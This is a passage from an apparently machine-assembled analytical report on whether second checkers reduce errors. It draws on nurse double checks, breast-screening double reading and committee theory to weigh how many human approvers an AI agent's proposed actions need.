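It is harder to say how much people loaf at work. Laboratory participants know that someone is observing them, which discourages loafing. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that the researchers behind the robot experiment would expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. But an engineer also has more reason to be careful than a student running a simulated plant, because the engineer will have to answer for a real mistake,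 such as helping to delete the only record of last year's bookings.

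## What did hospitals and screening programmes find when they measured second checks?

Second checks made little difference to medication errors in one hospital but improved results in breast screening. In a Sydney children's hospital, doses that two nurses had checked were wrong about as often as doses that only one had checked. The nurses almost always checked together, after one had told the other what to expect. In English breast screening, the second reader alone found about 9% of the cancers detected, yet the programme called back fewer women than the first readers would have on their own. Each reader records a verdict, and colleagues settle any disagreements.

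### Double checks on children's wards

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before patients receive them. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) dates the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors. Westbrook, a health systems researcher at Macquarie University, led a large observational study of double checks, published in 2021.

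Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared what the nurse gave with the patient's chart. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except giving a dose at the wrong time. This broad definition helps explain why the study found about 70 errors per 100 doses among medicines that required a double check.

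Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. It also required the two nurses to work independently, without telling each other details of the medicine before or during the check. In a *primed* check, by contrast, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for instance by holding up a syringe and naming the drug and the dose. The observers recorded these checks:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
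|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

A second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to have one for 416 of them. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and their adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower (interval 5% to 46%). Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so independence can't explain why these checks were associated with fewer errors.

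Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Westbrook's team estimated the total at about 133 nurse-hours a day across the 340-bed hospital, or A$2.7 million a year. Her 2026 article gives higher figures, about 300 hours a day and $4.5 million a year, for a hospital administering more than 3,000 doses a day.

### Why watching nurses can't settle the question

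The Sydney study could not establish whether double checks prevent errors, because doses were not randomly assigned to receive them. For example, nurses might request a second check for risky doses, which would go wrong 20% of the time without a second check, but not for routine doses, which go wrong 10% of the time. If the check halved errors, both groups would have a 10% error rate, and the check would appear to have no effect.

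The bias can also go in the other direction. Nurses were more likely to choose an optional check when they weren't multitasking, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer errors anyway. The analysis adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other factors, but not for anything the observers didn't record, such as a nurse's hunch that a dose looked wrong.

The comparison for compulsory checks is also limited because nurses complied so often that only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, and those doses may have been unusual in other ways. The confidence interval is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. The policy required independent checks, but the study had only 36 of them, too few to test their effect.

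Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed thirteen hospital studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the thirteen measured the effect of double checks on patient harm, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

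In their review *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. These studies may partly overlap with the laboratory experiments on automated aids by Skitka, Cymek and their colleagues. Because there are so few studies, the review is stronger evidence that nobody has demonstrated a benefit than that no benefit exists.

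### The case for independent checks

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, defends double checks if hospitals use them sparingly and the two people work separately. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which second checkers caught up to 95% of errors. Catching 95% would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. On this view, double checks work because the two people check separately, and the Sydney result reflects nurses' failure to do so.

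The 95% comes from pharmacy work and is the top of a wide range. The catch rate evidently depends a great deal on what the second person is told to look for. In another study that ISMP cites, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when using a general checklist and 80% when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers.

ISMP also expects independent checks to work better for some errors than for others. A colleague who calculates a dose separately will rarely repeat the first nurse's arithmetic mistake, but a confusing label that misled the first nurse may well mislead the second. In the theory of group judgment, the arithmetic mistake corresponds to private noise and the confusing label to shared noise. This suggests that a hospital should redesign a bad label instead of adding people to read it.

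Two randomised simulations support part of ISMP's case. For *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson planted errors in a simulated emergency. Double checks caught every wrong vial, compared with 54% for single checks, but only 33% of weight-based dosing errors, compared with 9% for single checks. Each group had only about twenty pairs of nurses, so these percentages are imprecise.

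In the other simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with errors planted among them, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check. They caught 66.3% of the errors alone and 77.7% with the second check.

A single check missed 33.7% of errors. Two equally good, fully independent nurses would have missed 11.4%, but pairs missed 22.3%. The second check therefore delivered roughly half of its theoretical gain, or about a third if we use the trial's adjusted estimate of an 11% improvement. The shortfall came partly from errors that both nurses found hard and partly from reduced effort, since the first checker in a pair tended to do worse than a nurse checking alone.

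Only experienced nurses benefited. They caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a second check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a second check, a difference that could easily be chance. It is unclear why experience should matter so much, and the result comes from a subgroup of a fairly small trial. Still, it suggests that a second junior person may not make up for the first one's inexperience.

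Independent checks can help in a simulation, but participants told Westbrook's team that they were not feasible on a busy ward. Hospital policies may not help much. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) examined 82 policies from English hospital organisations and found that 63% required independence, but only 26% gave any detail on how to do the check or why independence matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers who answered their survey, 4% said practice always followed the policy.

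The two sides are arguing partly about different questions. ISMP's evidence is about what a careful, separate check can catch, while the Sydney study is about what happens when a hospital makes such a check policy for most doses. A manager deciding whether to keep the rule needs the Sydney evidence, unless the hospital can change how nurses do the check.

### Dropping the second nurse

Britain and Australia are now working on ways to remove double checks. The British programme began in January 2025 and will run for five years. It aims to find out whether fewer double checks would reduce costs without increasing harm (Halligan, Baxter and colleagues, 2025). The current stage is a feasibility study on six wards or clinical services, which NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *SAM-I Feasibility Study* lists as running from September 2026 to September 2027.

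*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which hospital wards will make a careful single check the default for chosen medicines. The wards' electronic systems will stop prompting for a second signature on these medicines, but the protocol encourages new and temporary staff to ask a colleague about a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation. The study excludes cancer wards, which have their own checking procedures. Researchers will observe between 180 and 540 doses before the change and as many after it, too few to detect a modest rise in serious errors. The study is meant to establish whether wards can make the change and whether researchers can measure the results. A later randomised trial is meant to test safety.

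The Australian programme, Safe-Check, has A$5 million to replace double checks with "strengthened" single checks at ten hospitals. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* says the change could free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year and is safe for children, but the safety claim goes further than the evidence. Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, in which an American children's intensive care unit ended mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one unit, and other changes over those months could have hidden a small effect.

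Hospitals would probably keep some double checks even if those checks caught no mistakes. All 82 English policies required them for controlled drugs such as opioids, where a second nurse also makes theft harder.

### Two readers for every mammogram

In England's breast screening programme, two trained readers, often radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to *recall* her for further tests. Each reader must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. In this report's terms, a recall is a rejection, and clearing a woman who has cancer is a miss.

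When the readers disagree, others decide the case, a step called *arbitration*. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader for arbitration and 33 used a group of two or more. Some centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, to limit the number of recalls.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 centres. The table compares the recalls under three ways of using the same verdicts:

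| Who is recalled | Women | Share of those screened |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the first reader recalled | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Everyone either reader recalled | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Those recalled after arbitration | about 32,900 | 4.08% |

The one-veto rule, in the middle row, would have recalled 11,562 more women than the first readers alone. Arbitration removed about 17,000 recalls, more than the second readers had added.

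The programme detected 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader found. Without second readers, it would have detected about 6,430, so the second reading raised detection by nearly 10%, or one extra cancer per 1,284 women screened.

These numbers may overstate the benefit for two reasons. The first readers knew someone else would also look, and they might have been more careful working alone. The extra cancers were also less serious on average. About 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the other cancers, and the invasive cancers among the extra ones were smaller. Finding a small cancer early can save a life, but some would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm.

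A Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome* (Voogd, Strobbe and colleagues, 2018), found a similar increase in detection. It covered 99,013 mammograms for which neither reader knew the other's verdict. The first reader detected 616 cancers and the second detected another 82, an increase of 13%. The recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Second readers in England could often see the first reader's verdict, which the software hid for only 34% of women in Cooper and colleagues' data. Among women attending their first screening, the second reader recalled 74.7% of those the first had recalled when the verdict was visible, and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had cleared a woman, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. The data therefore showed no sign of second readers deferring to a colleague's all-clear, the kind of deference that would let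 a harmful action through. But the centres chose whether to hide verdicts, so other differences between them could have affected the comparison.

### Using AI to decide who gets a second reader

Radiologists are in short supply, and most mammograms show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to limit second readings to the women most likely to need them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

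ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected. But a screening programme can detect more cancers by finding ones that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which are found after a woman has been cleared and either before her next screening or within two years of her last.

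Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| | AI-supported | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did so narrowly, with an upper limit of 18%.

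The difference in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (p = .031), but it needs careful interpretation. The published rates work out to about 338 cancers detected at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the other group. That is about 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra detected cancers may have been growing too slowly to appear within two years, and some might never have caused symptoms.

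The MASAI trial shows that a screening programme can drop many second readings without an evident loss, provided it has a good way to choose which ones and gives the remaining readers better information. It doesn't show that second readers are useless, because women with high risk scores still had two readers, and the radiologists in the AI group had the software's marks to help them. We can't tell how well the same women would have fared with one reader and no AI.

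The group with ordinary double reading also allows a rough check of whether the two readers miss cancers independently. Suppose English double reading, like Swedish double reading, found 73.8% of all cancers. If the second reader alone contributed 8.9% of those, the first reader found about 67% of all cancers and missed 33%. The second reader then caught about one in five of the cancers the first missed, whereas an equally good, independent reader would have caught two in three. This calculation combines data from two countries. It also counts interval cancers that no reader could have seen at screening, so the second reader's share of the visible cancers the first missed must be higher.

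### Which field is more like approving an agent's actions?

By that rough estimate, the second mammogram reader catches no larger a share of a colleague's misses than the second nurse in Westbrook's simulation, who caught about a third. Double reading has a better record partly because the screening programme does more with the second reader's verdict. The two fields also differ in many ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

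| | Sydney wards | English breast screening | Approving an agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second look | Shared, after the first nurse describes the dose | Separate, though often with the first verdict visible | Usually separate, with earlier verdicts often visible |
| Disagreement | The two nurses sort it out | A third reader or a group decides | Under the one-veto rule, the action is blocked |
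| Feedback | Rare unless a patient comes to harm | Tests after each recall, and records of later cancers | Rare unless the action causes visible damage |
| The task | Many drugs, with different steps for each | One question, asked thousands of times a year | Many systems, with different risks for each |

Two approvers who open the same request on their own screens are more like two radiologists reading the same mammogram. If an engineer messages a colleague to say that the agent is only deleting an old copy of the bookings database and needs a second approval, the colleague's review is more like a primed check. The colleague already knows what to expect, and the quickest way to help is to say yes.

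The kind of difficulty also matters. When the first English reader recalled a woman and the second couldn't see that verdict, the second disagreed in more than a third of cases. Experts evidently form quite different impressions of the same image, so a second expert has something to add. A second approver will likewise help with requests that call for judgment, such as whether a configuration change is too risky to make on a Friday, but will help much less when the deciding fact isn't on the screen, such as the accountants' need for "bookings_old".

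Arbitration is the easiest of these conditions to copy. Sending only the disagreements to a third person would release some of the acceptable work that a one-veto rule blocks. In England the readers disagreed about roughly 3.5% of women, so arbitration required little extra reading. But an arbiter can mistakenly release a harmful action that one approver had correctly stopped.

Feedback is much harder for companies to supply. When a woman is recalled, tests show within weeks whether the reader was right, and cancer records later reveal many of the women whom both readers wrongly cleared. A company that rejects a deletion may never learn whether it would have done harm, and one that approves it may not find out for months. Software could give an agent's requests a risk score and send only the riskier ones to two people, much as MASAI did with mammograms. But the Swedish researchers could follow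 more than 100,000 women for up to two years to see what the single readers had missed. Companies would need a comparable record to tell whether their scores were sending the right requests to a second approver.

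## When is another approver worth the cost?

Another approver is worth adding if the losses they prevent exceed the combined cost of their time, the delay they cause and the legitimate work they block. This depends heavily on how often the agent proposes harmful actions and how much damage those actions would do, and an organisation will usually know both less precisely than the cost of a review. In the invented example below, a second approver is worth adding but a third is not. Using the second approver only for the most dangerous actions, or making actions reversible, can work better than having two or three approvers review every action.

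### The test

For any one kind of action, add an approver if

$$p\times L\times(\text{fall in joint miss rate})>\text{review time}+\text{delay}+\text{extra false rejections}$$

Here *p* is the base rate, *L* is the average loss if a harmful action runs, and both sides are measured in money per proposed action.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies a simpler rule to checking AI answers, which is to review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss the fault would cause. This rule assumes that a review catches every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that survive review, but its formula leaves out delay and correlated errors. Measuring an extra approver's benefit by the fall in the joint miss rate, the chance that all approvers miss a fault, accounts for the correlation.

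Suppose a company's agent proposes one harmful action in every 1,000, and each one that runs costs $200,000. A review takes an engineer six minutes, about as long as a second nurse's check took in Sydney, and costs $7.50. Each approver independently rejects 2% of acceptable actions by mistake, wasting $20 of work each time. The approvers review every request in parallel under the one-veto rule, and for now the delay costs nothing. The joint miss rates are the ones calculated earlier for a mix of easy and hard requests.

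With no approval at all, each proposed action would carry an expected loss of $200.

| Approver added | Joint miss rate | Expected loss prevented, per action | Cost, per action | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $180.00 | about $7.90 | $8,800 |
| Second | 3.25% | $13.50 | about $7.90 | $117,000 |
| Third | 1.675% | $3.15 | about $7.90 | $500,000 |

The second approver saves about $5.60 more than they cost on each action, or $56,000 over 10,000 actions. If the added delay costs more than that, the second approver is no longer worthwhile. The third approver costs about $4.70 more per action than they save, but would be worth having if a harmful action cost more than $500,000 instead of $200,000.

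### Correlated errors and reduced effort

If the approvers' errors were independent, the second approver would prevent $18 of expected loss per action and the third $1.80. Correlation lowers the second approver's value by a quarter but raises the third's by three-quarters, because the first two approvers miss more of the same harmful actions. At higher stakes, correlation can justify more approvers. If a harmful action cost $2 million, the test would support three approvers with independent errors and five with these correlated errors.

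That result depends on why the errors are correlated. Here, each extra person helps because an approver still has a 45% chance of catching a hard harmful action. In the earlier example, where everyone shares a false belief and the joint miss rate can't fall below 4%, a second approver would prevent about $11 in losses per action. A third would prevent only about 70 cents, less than if errors were independent. A company that knows only how often two approvers miss the same actions can't tell which situation it is in, or how much a third approver would help.

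Social loafing reduces the second approver's value further. Suppose that when two people share the task, each misses 10% of the easy harmful actions instead of 5%, and 65% of the hard ones instead of 55%. The pair then misses 5.125% of harmful actions, and adding the second approver prevents only $9.75 of harm per action. That still exceeds the cost, but the net gain falls by two-thirds, from $5.60 to about $1.90. In this example each person catches only about 6% fewer harmful actions because of loafing, a much milder effect than the 25% drop in Cymek's 2018 experiments.

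### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time and gives the point at which the second approver stops being worth the cost.

| Input | In the example | Not worth it if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are harmful | 1 in 1,000 | below about 1 in 1,700 |
| Loss from a harmful action | $200,000 | below about $117,000 |
| Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches | 67.5% | below about 39% |
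| Cost of a review | $7.50 | above about $13.10 |
| Cost of a false rejection | $20 | above about $306 |

The cost of a false rejection hardly matters here. The cost of a review matters more, but a company can calculate it from review times and wages. Estimates of the base rate of harmful actions and the loss from each one are the most likely to be wrong by a factor of ten. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the second approver prevents an expected loss of only $1.35 per action. If one in 100 is harmful, the second approver prevents $135 per action, and even the third prevents $31.50.

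The test uses the base rate and the loss only as a product, so a company needs to know only that product, which is the average loss per action if nobody checked. In this example, that average must exceed about $117 to justify a second approver and about $500 to justify a third.

A company needs a large sample to show that the base rate of harmful actions is low. If it carefully examines 1,000 past actions and finds none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to examine about 5,100 actions and find none harmful to rule out the break-even rate of one in 1,700.

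The other weak point is the share of misses that the second approver catches. In Westbrook's simulation, the second nurse caught about a third of what a single nurse missed. At that rate, the second approver here would prevent less than $7 in losses per action and would not be worth the money. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether AI agents are reliable enough for business use, also finds that the achievable reliability depends more on the assumed success rate of human reviewers than on the agents' own ability.

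There is some evidence on whether to estimate costs or correlations first. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models accept or reject items in four tasks, such as checking code. They compared majority voting with rules that set the required number of approvals according to the cost of each kind of error. Accounting for costs while treating errors as independent produced 82% of the total improvement, and modelling the correlations produced the other 18%. But the correlations changed the best rule in about 41% of cases. The voters were AI models, whose errors may not be correlated as people's are.

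Expected loss can also understate the case for another approver. A company that couldn't survive losing $200,000 should pay more than $13.50 to avoid an expected loss of $13.50. *A capture theory of committees* (2018) argues that a committee member may also be useful without knowing anything new, because each additional member makes the committee harder to bribe or pressure.

### Must everyone approve, or is one approval enough?

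In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare two extremes in how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, which is the one-veto rule. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one person rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. Inventors looking for investors face a polyarchy, since they need only one to say yes.

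Suppose each of two people independently approves a project with probability *a*. A hierarchy accepts it with probability $a^2$ and a polyarchy with probability $1-(1-a)^2$. The difference, $2a(1-a)$, is the chance that the two people disagree. As Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explain in an earlier version of the paper, the choice of structure therefore depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth undertaking on average.

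In the running example, two approvers would disagree about roughly 392 acceptable actions and about 1.35 harmful ones in every 10,000 requests. Blocking all of these would waste about $7,800 of work, while letting them all run would cost about $270,000. Requiring both approvals is clearly better here, and would stay better unless a false rejection cost more than about $690.

By these figures, sending disagreements to an arbiter with the same miss rates as the approvers would lose far more than it saves. The arbiter would save up to $7,700 by releasing nearly all of the acceptable actions, but would lose $63,000 on average by releasing harmful ones. An arbiter would be worth having only if they knew more than the approvers or demanded much stronger reassurance before letting a disputed action run. The trade-off is different in English breast screening, because recalling a healthy woman does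 her some harm and the programme has few radiologists to spare.

One approval can be enough when wrongly refusing an action is more dangerous than wrongly approving it. If an agent asks to disconnect a server that an intruder seems to be using, a company might reasonably let any one on-call engineer approve the request.

The comparison so far assumes that people judge the same way in either structure. When Sah and Stiglitz let people choose how strict to be, those in a polyarchy were stricter than those in a hierarchy, who knew that someone else would check or already had. Nobody in the model is lazy, and each person makes the best decision for their own part of the system. But the difference in strictness can reverse which structure does better. With fixed strictness, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. In one worked case where people adjusted their strictness and good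 and bad projects had equal stakes, the polyarchy earned more when fewer than half the projects were good. A company that compares the two structures using miss rates from people working alone could therefore pick the wrong one.

### The best number when every review costs money

If reviews were free, an organisation could get rid of its errors by adding enough independent reviewers and choosing a suitable voting rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) conclude in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that organisations stay fallible because reviews cost money, and they work out how many reviews are worth paying for.

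For a hierarchy in which each person sees only what the previous one accepted, let *a* be the chance that an approver accepts an acceptable action and *m* the chance that they miss a harmful one. In the terms used here, the best number of approvers is

$$n^*=\frac{\ln\left(\beta\,\dfrac{\ln m}{\ln a}\right)}{\ln(a/m)},\qquad \beta=\frac{p\left(L-\dfrac{e}{1-m}\right)}{(1-p)\left(R+\dfrac{e}{1-a}\right)}$$

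where *e* is the cost of one review and *R* is the cost of a false rejection. The ratio β compares what is at stake in harmful actions with what is at stake in acceptable ones. The terms in *e* account for the later reviews that an early rejection makes unnecessary.

With the running example's figures and independent errors, β is about 0.51 and the formula gives 1.78 approvers, so the best whole number is two, as the test above also found. A tenfold increase in the loss adds almost exactly one approver. More expensive reviews and a lower share of harmful actions both reduce the best number, so a company whose agent becomes safer should eventually remove an approver.

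Sah and Stiglitz also consider committees that can accept a project without unanimous support. They find that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals rises, but by less than the number of members. A company that goes from two approvers to five shouldn't automatically require five approvals. When members become more expensive, the committee size and the number of required approvals should both fall, with committee size falling by more.

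Sequential review saves a lot of money only when approvers reject many requests. In the running example, they reject about 2%, so it saves about 15 cents per action. Parallel review is then the better choice if the longer wait for sequential review costs more than that.

### What else the money could buy

With one approver, harmful actions still cost an average of $20 per proposed action. A second approver reduces that loss by $13.50 and costs about $7.90.

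Suppose instead that the company makes deletions reversible by moving databases to cheap storage for a while before erasing them. If this reduces the average loss from $200,000 to $20,000, it prevents $18 of expected loss per action, more than the second approver does. Reversible deletion is the better choice if it costs less than about $12.40 per action. Once it is in place, a second approver would prevent only $1.35 per action and would no longer be worth the cost.

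A mistake can be undone only if somebody notices it in time. If the agent deletes "bookings_old" in December and the company keeps deleted databases for only thirty days, the copy will be gone when the accountants ask for it in March. Some actions, such as emailing customers' details to a stranger, can't be undone at all.

Showing one approver better evidence can also be worth more than adding a second approver. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best screen reduced misses by more than a perfectly independent second volunteer would have. At the stakes in the running example, that screen would prevent about $62 in losses per action, and the second person about $50. The screen adds no wages for a second person, though someone has to build it and approvers may take longer to read it. The requests in the experiment were unusually hard, so the screen would probably help less on ordinary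 ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked an AI's output more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also hold for actions that an agent takes by itself.

Giving the same person more time looks less promising. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, asked people which of two lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger, and how confident they were. On pictures that most people judged correctly, the more confident of two answers was right 6.62 percentage points more often than the less confident one when the answers came from different people, but only 2.68 points more often when they came from the same person a week apart. Answers from different people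 had a correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.63 for one person's two answers, so a second look mostly repeated the first. *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors: Taking a Second Look is Not Enough* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) studied doctors who could choose when to reconsider a diagnosis. An approver will probably gain little from rereading the same screen for another six minutes, but could settle the question by spending that time on the phone to the accountants.

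The company could also spend the money on auditing actions the approver accepted. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a similar choice at an imaginary conference, where three AI reviewers select papers for human experts to judge. The organisers have the budget for 200 more expert reviews. Adding a fourth AI reviewer like the others would help them find at most 30 more good papers. If the AI reviewers tend to overlook the same papers, having experts check 192 of the papers that no AI reviewer selected would find at least 36 more good ones on average, and would also show how many the AI reviewers were missing. However, the fourth reviewer might use much less of the budget.

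An audit happens after the agent has acted, so it can prevent harm only if someone can still undo the action. But the cost test is mostly guesswork without estimates of the base rate of harmful actions and the first approver's miss rate, which an audit would provide.

### Sending only some actions to a second person

The $200,000 in the example is an average. Suppose a fifth of the harmful actions would each cost $600,000 and the rest $100,000. Suppose also that the company can tell which requests are of the expensive kind, and that these make up a fifth of all requests. For the cheaper kind, a second approver prevents an average loss of $6.75 per action and isn't worth adding. For the expensive kind, a second approver prevents $40.50 per action, and a third prevents $9.45 and is just worth adding.

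| Policy | Reviews per action | Net gain over one approver, per action |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvers for everything | 2.0 | $5.60 |
| Two approvers for the expensive fifth, one for the rest | 1.2 | $6.50 |
| Three approvers for the expensive fifth, one for the rest | 1.4 | $6.80 |

Having the second approver review only the most expensive fifth of actions saves four-fifths of that approver's time and still increases the net gain, but it lets more of the cheaper harmful actions through.

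Some designs already sort actions this way. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person, depending on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that software handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect.

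Sorting tools by reversibility is hard. For *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer rated the reversibility of 148 of 150 agent tools on a five-class scale. Only 75 ratings matched the draft classification, and nearly all the others differed in the same direction. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether it might fail. The reviewer was a co-author who mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so independent raters might have disagreed even more.

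A company should also be wary of setting the number of approvers by how much appears to be at stake. The name "bookings_old" suggests that deleting it by mistake would do little harm, so the deletion might never reach a second person. A rule requiring two approvers for every deletion without a tested backup would cover this deletion.

It can still be worth reviewing some low-stakes actions. An agent may build later work on an error that nobody caught, so harm can grow as the unreviewed share rises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model. In one of its cases, the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, but the best policy is still to review about a fifth of actions.

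### When the first approver is confidently wrong

Second reviews can also be limited to cases where there is some doubt. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six existing sets of human and AI judgments, on subjects including skin cancer and deepfake videos. On all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The AI alone was even more accurate on every set, so the reason to use the tree is to have a person approve each decision.

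In the running example, suppose the AI has the same miss rates and false rejection rate as a person and finds the same requests hard. The second person would then see about 4% of requests. The tree would gain about $7.30 per action over one approver, before paying for the AI, which is more than the $5.60 gained by having a second person review everything. But 6.4% of harmful actions would run, nearly twice as many as with two human approvers. Most of these would never reach the second person because the first person and the AI had both accepted them.

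Relying on the first approver's doubts is riskier. Suppose the first approver refers the 10% of requests they feel least sure about, and the second catches the usual two-thirds of the misses among them, meaning harmful actions that the first would otherwise accept. This does better than sending every request to the second approver only if the referred requests contain at least 47% of all the misses. If the first approver's doubts were unrelated to their errors, the referred requests would contain 10% of the misses, and the gain would shrink to about 56 cents per action. If they contained less than about 6%, the second reviews would cost more than they saved.

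People can be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. Koriat's experiments included pictures that most people judged wrongly. On these, the better performer in each pair was right 26.6% of the time, but the more confident of the two answers was right only 19.9% of the time. Koriat concludes that people are more confident in answers that are widely shared, whether or not those answers are true. For example, people asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia are more likely to be wrong when they feel sure.

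Confident people also look for less evidence that might change their minds. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) found that when doctors felt highly confident in an initial diagnosis, they searched for less information, judged it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often. An approver who is sure that "bookings_old" is a forgotten copy probably won't call the accountants or refer the request to a colleague.

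The first person to handle Citibank's mistaken payment had no doubts about it, so under a rule that required a second approver only when the first was unsure, the payment would have gone through without one. A rule based on the size of the payment would have brought in a second approver, though that person might also have missed the mistake.

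## How can approvers' errors be made more independent?

An organisation can hide each approver's verdict from the others, show approvers different evidence, choose people with different weaknesses, or pair a person with a machine check. Hiding verdicts takes little effort, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it helps. Using different evidence and different expertise looks more promising for cases like Citibank's, where everyone believed the same wrong thing, though the support for this is mostly theoretical. An organisation can measure how often its approvers miss the same harmful actions by putting known examples among the real requests, but it will need several hundred of them.

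### Hiding the first verdict

A second approver who can't see the first one's verdict can't copy it or relax because of it. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tested this in two experiments where people did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant. One task was quality control, which participants did alone or in turn with a partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. When the second checker couldn't see the first one's ratings, neither partner slackened. Second checkers who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings checked less, a drop Cymek calls very large, and didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. Even so, pairs in both experiments checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

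Cymek then ran two experiments in which people had only one task. The 117 participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In one experiment, the second checker couldn't see the first one's marks. In the other, the second checker saw marks that were supposedly a partner's but really came from a script. The script marked every target for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed all nine in the last quarter. The table shows the average number of targets found out of nine.

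| | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden (average of all four quarters) | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
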